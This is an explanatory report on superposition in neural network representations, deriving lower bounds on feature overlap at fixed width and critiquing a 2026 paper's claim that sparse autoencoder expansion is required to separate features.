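# Can training alone separate the features in a neural representation, or must the representation be widened?

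## Features, interference and four meanings of independence

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, in a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation vector, and the length of that list, d, is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, want to read from the activation vector which properties of the input the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. They call these properties features. Networks seem to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features share dimensions, and an attempt to read one picks up traces of others.

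Researchers disagree about whether training can undo this sharing or whether the representation has to be widened. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, wrote that "optimization alone cannot restore feature independence" and called for a wider, sparse representation. This claim can be true or false depending on which procedures count as "optimisation" and "expansion", and on which of the at least four senses of "independence" in this literature is meant.

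### Features as directions

Take a layer with only two dimensions, so that each activation vector is a point in a plane. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that every feature has its own direction in this space, and that the network records a feature by adding its direction to the vector, scaled by the feature's strength. With n features of strengths f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation vector is

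h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

Word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words in a language model, provide familiar evidence that features correspond to directions. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this result but cautions that the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. The hypothesis is only that the step from feature strengths to activation vector is linear.

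Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. It also leans towards the view that the representation must be widened, because it defines features by what a larger network would separate.

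Most features are absent from most inputs, a condition called sparsity. A language model may have a feature for a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments such models read), and that feature is zero nearly all the time. If a layer represents 1,000 features and each is active on one input in a hundred, about ten are active at once. The number active at once, k, often matters more than the total number, n.

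### Superposition and interference

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a space of d dimensions has room for d. If there are more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, and they can overlap even when there are d or fewer. Suppose "French" points along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0.6, 0.8). The simplest way to read out a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. A French poem produces the vector (1, 0), so the French readout returns 1. An English contract produces (0.6, 0.8), so the French readout returns 0.6 even though the contract contains no French, and this false signal is called interference.

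In general, the readout may use a direction v other than w. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a linear reading of feature i into a signal, ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩fᵢ, and a cross-talk term, the sum of ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ over all other features j. Angle brackets stand for the dot product. Interference therefore depends on how much the readout direction overlaps with the other features' directions and how often those features are active.

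Superposition is overlap that leaves the features recoverable. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition when every feature has a nonzero dot product with at least one other and a single decoder recovers all of them to within a chosen error. The French and legal directions meet both conditions, as a calculation below confirms, even though there are only two of them in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the word only when there are more features than dimensions, which is the typical case and the one that causes trouble.

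Elhage and colleagues showed how such an arrangement comes about by training a very small network to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network had a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was zero four times in five, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Ordinary training produced this overlap because, when features were sparse, it lowered the loss, the error score that training minimises.

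### Mixed neurons without overlapping features

In this literature, a neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector in a layer that treats its coordinates separately, usually by applying a function such as ReLU to each one. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

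Superposition would explain such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But such neurons can also occur without superposition, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features start on the two axes, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). If the features have strengths 3 and 1, the activation vector is about (1.41, 2.83). Both neurons now respond to both features, and neither strength can be determined from one neuron alone. Yet the dot product of the activation vector with w₁ is still 3, and with w₂ it is 1. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

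The same holds at any width. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron can help represent every input, which makes each neuron extremely polysemantic, even when the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions. The example assumes, however, that the layer can hold negative numbers. A ReLU applied to the rotated vector would erase the −0.71 that appears when the second feature is active alone, causing some interference. Functions of this kind make features more likely to line up with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a "privileged basis".

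Polysemantic neurons can also be useful to a network that has no shortage of room. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, considers a network that has to multiply two inputs, x and y. A natural method uses the identity xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4, with neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. Someone who varied one input at a time would see neurons that react to x and also to y, and might suspect superposition in a problem that has exactly two dimensions. (One could also say that x+y and x−y are the real features here, a point Chan grants.)

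If neurons are mixed only because of a rotation, another rotation unmixes them without widening the representation. But rotation doesn't change the angles between directions, so it can't remove overlap caused by having too many of them.

### Four meanings of independence

The examples so far already involve different properties that writers call independence.

| Meaning | Condition | Depends on | Possible with more features than dimensions? |
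|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions | ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = 0 for every pair | The weights | No |
| Statistically independent values | The strength of one feature carries no information about the others | The data | Yes |
| Separate readability | A readout recovers each feature to within a set error | The weights, the data and the permitted readout | Sometimes |
| One neuron per feature | Each direction lies along its own coordinate axis | The weights and the choice of coordinates | No |

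If each feature has its own neuron, the feature directions are orthogonal, and features with orthogonal directions can be read separately because each dot product returns exactly one strength. Neither implication holds in reverse. The rotated pair has orthogonal directions without a neuron for each feature. The French and legal directions overlap, yet both features can be read exactly with better-chosen readout vectors. For French, the vector (1, −0.75) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on the English contract at (0.6, 0.8) and still gives 1 on the French poem. For legal text, (0, 1.25) works in the same way. These readouts are somewhat more sensitive to noise, because each vector is a quarter longer than the feature direction it replaces.

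This trick fails once the plane contains a third feature direction, because no readout other than zero is perpendicular to two different directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of more features than dimensions, with two features represented as +1 and −1 in a single dimension. A ReLU readout assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second. It errs only when both are active and cancel to zero, which happens on one input in 10,000 if the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of either feature, however rare they become. Whether features are "separately readable" therefore depends on the readout and the data.

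Statistical independence is distinct from the other three meanings. In particular, it neither implies perpendicular directions nor follows from them. In the pentagon experiment the feature values were independent by construction, yet the directions overlapped. In other runs Elhage and colleagues made groups of features switch on and off together, and the network tended to give the members of a group perpendicular directions when it had enough dimensions. If features are properties of the input, correlations between them are facts about the data, so neither retraining nor widening a network will change them. For example, texts that mention December tend to mention Christmas.

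Interference can, however, be helpful when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of which words occur in passages of text, and found that it represented related words along overlapping directions. When "December" was active, its overlap with "Christmas" raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually right because the two words tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. This is a reason to doubt that features should always be orthogonal, at least in a network trained to reconstruct its input.

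### Optimisation and expansion

Optimisation here means changing a network's weights, or the objective that training minimises, while keeping the layer's width fixed. Training for longer and adding a penalty that discourages neurons from firing both count.

Expansion raises the number of neurons, or the number of directions available for describing the activations. The most literal way to expand is to widen a layer, which normally adds parameters. For example, doubling both sides of a 512-by-512 weight matrix quadruples its entries. A designer can also add neurons without adding parameters by giving each neuron fewer connections. A hundred neurons with 100 incoming weights each use 10,000 weights, and so do 400 neurons with 25 each. Which quantity to hold fixed is debatable. Elhage and colleagues regard computation as the real constraint, and point to mixture-of-experts models, which run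 only a few blocks of neurons on each input and so can have many more neurons for a similar amount of computation.

The remaining version leaves the trained network unchanged. A researcher fits an overcomplete dictionary, a set of M directions with M greater than d, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues did this for a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. The layer still had 512 neurons afterwards, and any interference in the network's computation remained. A dictionary separates features for the researcher, whereas a wider layer can separate them for the network's later computation, so evidence that one works is only indirect evidence about the other.

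Expansion also relies on optimisation. The usual tool for fitting a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries and is trained by gradient descent like any other network. Bricken and colleagues used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The SAE that Park and colleagues recommend also learns by minimising a loss. Expansion and optimisation therefore always come together, although the phrase "optimization alone", taken literally, opposes them. The dispute is over whether to optimise the network's own weights at a fixed width or a larger set of directions with a demand for sparsity.

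### The three routes of 2022

The choice between training alone and widening the representation goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.), which describes three ways to resolve superposition: build models without it, find an overcomplete set of directions after training, or combine the two by changing the model just enough to make that search easier.

"Toy Models of Superposition" does not rule out training a model without superposition. In its toy models, a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations removed superposition at fixed width but raised the loss. Superposition also appeared and disappeared in sharp transitions, which suggested that every model might have some regime without it. However, if language models gain a lot by packing in rare features, a model of the same width without superposition would perform much worse. Fitting a dictionary after training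 avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. The paper also considers a mixed approach, which reduces superposition during training to make the dictionary easier to fit afterwards. It argues that training should settle where slightly more or less superposition makes almost no difference to the loss, so a small reduction should barely raise it.

A year later Bricken and colleagues gave up on models without superposition and turned to dictionaries. They class the abandoned route under "architectural approaches", but it involves training the model so that few neurons fire at once, in the extreme case only one. This report counts that as optimisation, because it changes the training and leaves the width alone. They report that the training eliminated superposition, but they judged the approach non-viable because individual neurons remained polysemantic. Their verdict therefore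 concerns one particular meaning of independence, that each neuron responds to a single feature.

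## How far a layer of fixed width can separate its features

Training at a fixed width can rotate the feature vectors, change their lengths and drop some features, but it cannot add a dimension. When n directions share d dimensions and n is greater than d, some overlap always remains, and a short calculation gives the smallest possible amount.

### The smallest possible overlap

If every feature direction has length 1, the dot product of two directions depends only on the angle between them. For n features, the Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of these dot products, with ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. If the features are orthogonal, it is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The question is how close the Gram matrix can come to the identity.

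The argument uses the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes.

1. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal sums to n. This sum, the trace, always equals the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. The directions have only d coordinates, so the matrix has rank at most d. In other words, at most d of its eigenvalues differ from zero. None of them is negative.
3. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. If d numbers sum to n, their squares have the smallest total when each number is n/d, and that total is n²/d.
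4. The diagonal contributes n of this. The squared overlaps between different features therefore sum to at least n²/d − n, which is n(n − d)/d.

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane reach the minimum for n = 3 and d = 2. Each dot product is −1/2, so the six off-diagonal entries contribute 1/4 each and add up to 1.5. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned also reaches the minimum for n = 5 and d = 2, which is 7.5.

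The worst pair must overlap at least as much as the average pair. Dividing the total by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries and taking the square root therefore shows that at least one pair must overlap by √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. This is the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974. Engineers use it to design signals that interfere as little as possible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set of directions meets the bound exactly only if every pair overlaps by the same amount and the directions cover all dimensions evenly. The triangle meets the bound. The pentagon covers the plane evenly, but its worst pairs overlap by 0.81, against a bound of 0.61.

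### 4,096 features in 512 dimensions

Park and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on vectors of length 512. If a layer of 512 dimensions represents 4,096 features, their squared overlaps sum to at least 4,096 × 3,584 / 512 = 28,672. This sum is spread over almost 16.8 million off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. At that minimum, the average squared overlap is about 0.0017 and the root-mean-square overlap is about 0.041, which corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees.

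On any one input, only the active features interfere. Suppose ten other features are active, each with strength 1 or −1 at random. Their contributions partly cancel, leaving a typical interference of √10 × 0.041, or about 0.13, against a signal of 1. (If all ten contributions had the same sign, they would add up to 0.41.) So although no training method can get below 28,672, the interference on a typical input can still be small.

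The same calculation for 4,096 features at other widths gives:

| Width d | Least total squared overlap | Root-mean-square overlap | Typical cross-talk from ten active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 61,440 | 0.061 | 0.19 |
| 512 | 28,672 | 0.041 | 0.13 |
| 1,024 | 12,288 | 0.027 | 0.086 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 reduces the cross-talk by about a third, and the cross-talk disappears only when there is a dimension for every feature. Adding features increases it surprisingly little. The minimum root-mean-square overlap levels off at 1/√d as n grows, so for a million features in 512 dimensions it is only about 0.044.

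A low total does not guarantee that the features are distinguishable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) describes an extreme case in which several features share each of d perpendicular directions. With eight features on each of 512 directions, every feature overlaps completely with seven others and not at all with the rest. The total is 4,096 × 7 = 28,672, the same minimum as before, but no readout of any kind can tell which of the eight features on a direction is active.

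A layer can also have a low total overlap without training. Random directions in 512 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of about 1/√512, or 0.044, which is only 7% above the minimum for 4,096 features. If a network starts from random directions, even a perfect optimiser could therefore reduce the total overlap only slightly.

Trained networks can do much worse than this. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The Welch bound for this case is 0.43, but a feature's largest overlap with any other was typically about 0.8. Part of the gap was unavoidable, because reaching the bound requires all overlaps to be equal, and at most six directions in four dimensions can meet that condition. But the 12 axes of the 24-cell, a regular four-dimensional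 solid, have no overlap above 0.5, so a better arrangement was possible at the same width. Adding training data for an underrepresented group of features reduced their overlap towards the average.

### What a linear readout can recover

Although the directions for "French" and "legal text" overlapped, a different choice of readout vectors removed the interference between them. With more features than dimensions, a better readout can still reduce interference, but only to a limit. Borobia and colleagues prove that the minimum of n(n − d)/d applies to every linear readout that returns each feature at full strength. The proof barely changes, because the table of products ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ between readout vectors and feature directions still has trace n and rank at most d, and the squared entries of any such table sum to at least n²/d. The full-strength condition is necessary because shrinking the readout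 vectors can make the interference tiny, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor.

Each feature also has its own limit. For feature i, the least total squared cross-talk that any full-strength linear readout can achieve is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ, the feature's leverage, is between 0 and 1. A feature with leverage 1 can be read without cross-talk. If the feature directions span the whole layer, the leverages sum to the layer's width d, so with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions the average leverage is 1/8. Overall cross-talk is lowest when every feature has this leverage.

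The training objective strongly affects how close a network comes to that even division. In experiments with 400 small networks, Borobia and colleagues compared a loss based on the square of the error with one based on its fourth power. Under the squared loss, the cross-talk left by the best linear readout was between 18.6 and 32.3 times the minimum, so some features must have had very little leverage. Under the fourth-power loss, it was within 0.02% of the minimum. These results are good evidence that changing the objective alone can remove a lot of avoidable interference, at least for a linear readout. The size of the effect may be different in large models, because these networks were at most 400 dimensions wide and all learned one family of tasks.

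A readout that may return features at reduced strength can achieve a lower average error. Shi and colleagues give the limit for uncorrelated features that each have variance 1. The expected squared error, summed over features, is then the squared distance between the table of products and the identity. The identity has n eigenvalues equal to 1, and a table of rank d can match only d of them, so the error is at least n − d. In the example, this minimum is 3,584 out of a total variance of 4,096, so the best linear readout explains one eighth of the variance. Plain dot products give an error of at least 28,672, which is seven times the error from guessing zero for every feature.

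A readout with cross-talk of only 0.13 has a higher average squared error than guessing zero because each feature is nearly always zero. If about ten of the 4,096 features are active at a time, each has a variance of roughly 0.0024. Cross-talk of 0.13 has a variance of 0.017, seven times as large, and it disturbs the reading on every input. Most of the squared error therefore comes from small errors on the many inputs where the feature is absent. On a single input, however, a reading near 1 stands out clearly from readings of around 0.13, and a nonlinear readout can use this difference.

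### Capacity as a budget

Overlap can also be expressed as a division of the layer's dimensions among its features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, wᵢ⟩² / (⟨wᵢ, w₁⟩² + ⟨wᵢ, w₂⟩² + … + ⟨wᵢ, wₙ⟩²).

The numerator is the feature's squared overlap with itself, and the denominator is that value plus its squared overlaps with all the other features. A feature orthogonal to every other has capacity 1, which means it has a full dimension to itself. Two features in opposite directions have capacity 1/2 each, and the five in a pentagon have 2/5 each. The French and legal directions, which overlap by 0.6, have 1/1.36 each, or about 0.74, so together they use only about 1.47 of the two available dimensions.

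The capacities of all features sum to at most d. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Spectral Superposition* by showing that a feature's capacity is at most its leverage. The leverages sum to the rank of the matrix of feature directions, which is at most d. If 4,096 features share 512 dimensions equally and waste none of them, each has a capacity of 1/8.

Ivanov and colleagues also ran 3,200 training experiments on toy networks with 1,024 features, at widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 99%. In all of them, the features' capacities summed to nearly the full width of the layer. At that point, training can give one feature more capacity only by taking it from others.

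Scherlis and colleagues worked out how training should divide a layer's capacity among features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature, except those important enough to get a full dimension and those unimportant enough to get none. Whether any features share dimensions depends on the data. In their model, a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, it depends on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions. A feature that equals 1 or −1 at random on a fraction p of inputs, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing becomes possible once such features are active on fewer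 than a third of inputs.

In the same model, suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, all but one of them equally important. A weight about eight times that of each other feature is enough to give the remaining one its own dimension, whatever the kurtosis. If 100 features each took a full dimension, the other 3,996 would share 412, and their lowest possible root-mean-square overlap would rise only from 0.041 to 0.047. Training at a fixed width can therefore separate a chosen set of features completely, as long as the set is small compared with the width and slightly more interference among the remaining features is acceptable.

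### When features are correlated

The overlap bounds hold for any data, because they depend only on the directions. The harm the overlap does, however, depends on which features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes measuring "effective interference" by weighting each overlap by how often the two features are active together. This measure is zero for two features that never occur together, however much their directions overlap. It therefore seems to understate the interference for someone who wants to read features with dot products. If no French legal texts existed, the measure would be zero for the French and legal features, but the French readout would still return 0.6 on every English contract.

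If features are related, complete separation may also be the wrong target. Let G be the matrix of similarities that the directions ought to have. If G is the identity, for example, the target is for every feature to be orthogonal to every other. The closest match to G in a layer of width d keeps the d largest eigenvalues of G and their eigenvectors, and discards the rest. The squared error, summed over all entries, equals the sum of the squares of the discarded eigenvalues, so it is zero if G has rank d or less.

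When the target is the identity, this rule gives an error of n − d again, since every discarded eigenvalue is 1. Other targets are much easier to fit. Suppose the target places 12 months evenly around a circle, with the similarity of each pair equal to the cosine of the angle between them. This G has only two nonzero eigenvalues, both 6, so a plane holds all 12 directions without error, even though neighbouring months overlap by 0.87. *Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations* (2026) applies the same rule to a target in which all classes are equally far apart. Ten classes have nine nonzero eigenvalues of 10/9 each, so they fit exactly into nine dimensions, but five dimensions leave an error of 4 × (10/9)², or about 4.9.

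The smallest possible error of a linear readout of the feature values is the sum of all but the d largest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, this time not squared. If the features are correlated, the matrix has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so the error can be far below the minimum for uncorrelated features. For example, if a third feature's value is always the average of the first two, two dimensions are enough to read all three without error.

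Prieto and colleagues tested whether networks with a ReLU at the output use such correlations. They began with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circular pattern, like those of the months, and compressed them into layers of different widths. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle so that neighbours reinforced each other, as a purely linear network did. With between six and ten dimensions, it instead arranged them in pairs of opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. With 12 dimensions, it made all the features orthogonal.

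Their main experiment, with word lists, used 10,000 frequent words from Wikipedia articles and about 1.6 million training samples. The months again formed a circle. No two of their directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in which months appeared. Context mattered even more for reconstructing rarer words. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network reconstructed almost none of it, but on real text it explained more than half of the variance. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles". "Christmas" on its own produced a reading of only 0.2, and the surrounding words again helped in 81% of cases. The network combined the ReLU with a negative bias, a constant that lowers every reading, to avoid reporting "Christmas" when the words that usually accompany it appeared without it.

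Sharing directions in this way also keeps the weights small. In a network that treats interference as noise, each of the n directions must have a length of about 1, so their squared lengths sum to about n. In a network that projects the data onto its d main axes, the sum is only d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the first sum is about 10,000 and the second is 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore pushes networks towards overlapping directions for related features. Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters of related words at width 200 and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters returned when they added weight decay.

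Directions taken from real language models are also unevenly spread. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 sets, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a model's own layers. Even with the best linear readout, all 40 had more cross-talk than random directions of the same shape, exceeding the minimum by 0.6% to 20%. For one model, they compared ten autoencoders trained on its activations with ten trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy. Cross-talk in those trained on the copy was within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the model had learned. Correlations between features are one plausible cause.

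Constructive interference improves a narrow layer's reconstruction without making its features separately readable. The network's output for "Beatles" depends largely on the surrounding words, so it would probably miss a stray mention in an article about something else. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance fell into sensible clusters, so a meaningful position is weak evidence that a layer represents a feature accurately. When Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the months became nearly orthogonal at a width where the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped.

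## The 2026 argument that expansion is required

Park and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the limit on overlap. They argue that a narrow layer distorts the distances between its activation vectors, and that only a wider, sparse representation can correct them. They need accurate distances because they want to compare images of neurons by how close the images' vectors are.

The researchers grew the neurons from stem cells of healthy people and of patients with Parkinson's disease, and stained the nuclei, the mitochondria and the lysosomes (the cell's recycling compartments). They used more than 100,000 images to train a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same filters at every position of an image. The CNN learned to distinguish healthy neurons from neurons with one of three mutations, labelled SNCA×3, GBA and LRRK2. It outputs a vector of 512 numbers for each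 of 64 × 64 positions in an image, and the researchers trained the SAEs on these vectors.

The argument has four parts:

1. The network represents n features in d dimensions, with n greater than d. Let G again be the matrix of target similarities. The Gram matrix of the feature directions cannot then equal G, and the squared error, summed over all entries, is at least (Tr G − d)²/(n − d). Tr G is the trace of G.
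2. The dot product of two activation vectors is a sum over pairs of features, weighted by the entries of the Gram matrix. An error in the Gram matrix therefore changes the dot product, and with it the distance between the two inputs.
3. An SAE has M outputs, called latents, of which only about K are active on any input. Two inputs should share about K²/M active latents, which goes to zero as M grows. The interference then disappears, and distances between latent vectors reflect only real differences between inputs.
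4. Since the error in the Gram matrix is positive whenever d is less than n, training cannot remove it, so "a transition to high-dimensional sparse representations via SAEs is required".

### The printed bound is wrong for related features

If G is the identity, the formula gives n − d, which agrees with the limit derived earlier. But the formula depends on G only through its trace, which is n whenever every feature has similarity 1 with itself. It then gives n − d no matter how similar the features are to one another.

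Two features in one dimension are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the features should point the same way, so that all four entries of G are 1. Setting W = [1, 1] gives both features the direction 1 and reproduces G exactly, so the error is zero, but the formula gives a lower bound of (2 − 1)²/(2 − 1) = 1. The bound is further off for the 12 months on a circle, which fit in a plane without error, while the formula gives (12 − 2)²/10 = 10. For ten equally distant classes in five dimensions, the bound is only slightly too high, at 5 against a true minimum of about 4.94.

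Park and colleagues introduced G to allow for related features, but correlation makes the formula fail. They describe the concepts in real data as densely correlated.

Replacing d in the numerator with the sum of the d largest eigenvalues of G corrects the bound, giving (Tr G − that sum)²/(n − d). For the two features on a line, the largest eigenvalue is 2, so the corrected bound is zero, as it should be. Like the exact minimum, the corrected bound is positive only if the rank of G exceeds the layer's width, here 512. The paper plausibly infers a bottleneck from the diversity of biological states, but it doesn't estimate that rank for neuron images.

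Park and colleagues also let G vary with context, so two features may be similar in one kind of cell and unrelated in another. But the layer has only one set of feature directions, and so only one Gram matrix, which cannot equal two different targets. This mismatch would cause error at any width.

### How much overlap distorts distances

The squared distance between two activation vectors depends only on the differences between their feature values and on the Gram matrix. If two inputs have the same feature values, the distance is therefore zero, however much the feature directions overlap. This contradicts Park and colleagues' "geometric noise floor", a minimum distance that supposedly keeps even identical states apart. Their inequality subtracts interference from the dot product of the two vectors but leaves out the same interference in the vectors' lengths, and the two cancel when the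 states are identical.

They also describe a "resolution ceiling", where some features must overlap positively, which pulls unrelated inputs together. This is true only when there are more than twice as many features as dimensions, according to a classical result of Rankin's that Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) restate in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*. With up to twice as many, features can be placed in opposite directions along each axis, so 512 dimensions have room for 1,024 features with no positive overlaps.

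Training can even favour arrangements without positive overlap. Alcala and colleagues found that these were exactly the best arrangements for an idealised classifier with between d + 2 and 2d classes in d dimensions, in the limit where the loss depends only on the worst-separated example. However, features in opposite pairs can cancel each other. With more than 2d features, at least one pair must overlap positively, so the claim is correct for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

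The argument doesn't address whether the distortion is large enough to matter. A nonzero error in the Gram matrix may leave the ordering of distances unchanged. For example, if three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and each input has exactly one of them active, the squared distance between two inputs with different active features is 3, whereas with orthogonal directions it would be 2. Since all the distances grow by the same factor, no input gets a different nearest neighbour. The distortion can do harm when several features are active. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the input is indistinguishable from one with no active features.

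A more realistic case uses the same 4,096 features in 512 dimensions at the minimum total overlap. If two inputs each have ten active features of strength 1 and share none, their squared distance should be 20. Interference typically changes this by about 1.1 if the overlaps have random signs, while each shared feature would lower it by 2. Interference of this size could sometimes hide the difference between sharing no features and sharing one, but it would hardly ever hide the difference between sharing none and sharing five. Real features are unlikely to have random overlaps, and the distortion could be considerably larger. "Corrupted" could mean anything from slight distortion to complete confusion, and the algebra alone doesn't determine how badly a given network is affected.

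### What K²/M describes

The expression K²/M comes from treating the active latents as a random draw. Each latent is active on a fraction K/M of inputs, so two unrelated inputs both activate it with probability (K/M)². Multiplying by the M latents gives an average of K²/M shared latents per pair of inputs. One SAE in the paper has 4,096 latents, of which 7.6 are active on average, so the formula gives 0.014 shared latents per pair, or one in about 70 pairs.

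Some inputs are related, though. Two images that both show mitochondria crowded around the nucleus should activate the same latent, if there is one for that pattern. If the K²/M formula held for every pair of inputs, nearly all pairs would share no latents, and the distances between them would carry almost no information about which inputs are similar. Park and colleagues' distance tests can succeed only to the extent that similar inputs share more latents than the formula predicts.

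The formula also does not include d. A code with 512 latents, of which 2.7 are active, has the same expected overlap (0.014) as the code with 4,096 latents, of which 7.6 are active. The overlap is small because the codes are sparse, and a layer can be sparse at its original width. Expansion allows more latents to be active for the same overlap, so the code can describe an input in more detail. This makes expansion helpful but does not show that it is required.

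Park and colleagues also say that sparse activation makes the feature directions themselves orthogonal, but this confuses those directions with the axes of the SAE's latent space. An SAE writes each input as a list of M latent values, and the axes of that M-dimensional space are perpendicular by construction. The axes of the CNN's 512-dimensional space are perpendicular too, yet its neurons still mixed features. The feature directions are the columns of the SAE's decoder, which lie in the original 512 dimensions and are subject to the same limit as before. As M grows, their smallest possible root-mean-square overlap rises towards 0.044, whereas Park and colleagues say the overlaps go to zero.

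Measurements on language models agree with the geometry. Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The largest had 16 times as many directions as the smallest. The best linear readout left cross-talk 6.7% above the minimum for the smallest dictionary and 7.3% above the minimum for the largest. The minimum is higher for a larger dictionary.

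Perpendicular axes would help if each latent tracked exactly one true feature. The derivation assumes this, since it substitutes the true feature values for the latent values to conclude that distances between latent vectors match the true distances. Whether SAEs recover true features is an empirical question, and they often fail to do so.

The argument also changes its target halfway through. The first target is G, the matrix of similarities between related features, which the narrow layer fails to match. The second is orthogonality between features, which is presented as the SAE's advantage. If the features are related, making them orthogonal is itself an error. For the 12 months, orthogonal directions have a total squared error of 60 against the circular target. An SAE could still express the relation between neighbouring months by activating their latents together, but then the active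 sets overlap and K²/M no longer applies.

Finally, an SAE's latents are a function of the activations. Two inputs with the same activation vector have the same latents, so the SAE can't recover a distinction that the vector has lost. It can make a surviving distinction easier to find, for instance by a linear readout or a distance. That may be very useful, but the narrow layer already contained the information.

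### The dictionaries

Park and colleagues varied the number of latents and λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. For each SAE, they measured the share of the activations' variance that it failed to reconstruct and the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the four groups from the latents. They also computed the mean inner product between decoder directions to indicate remaining superposition.

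| Latents | λ | Active on average | In use at all | Unexplained variance | Probe accuracy (%) | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CNN, 512 dimensions) | – | – | 512 | – | 90.31 | – |
| 600 | 50 | 4.9 | 587 | 0.34 | 89.24 | 0.160 |
| 1,024 | 800 | 2.7 | 1,021 | 0.73 | 88.48 | 0.104 |
| 2,048 | 800 | 4.2 | 2,035 | 0.53 | 89.63 | 0.089 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 3,850 | 0.24 | 89.52 | 0.099 |
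| 4,096 | 800 | 7.6 | 3,970 | 0.40 | 89.52 or 89.88 | 0.082 |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 3,866 | 0.72 | 88.23 | 0.052 |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 3,733 | 0.30 | 89.91 | 0.104 |

(The paper lists the SAE with 4,096 latents and λ = 800 twice, with two different accuracies.)

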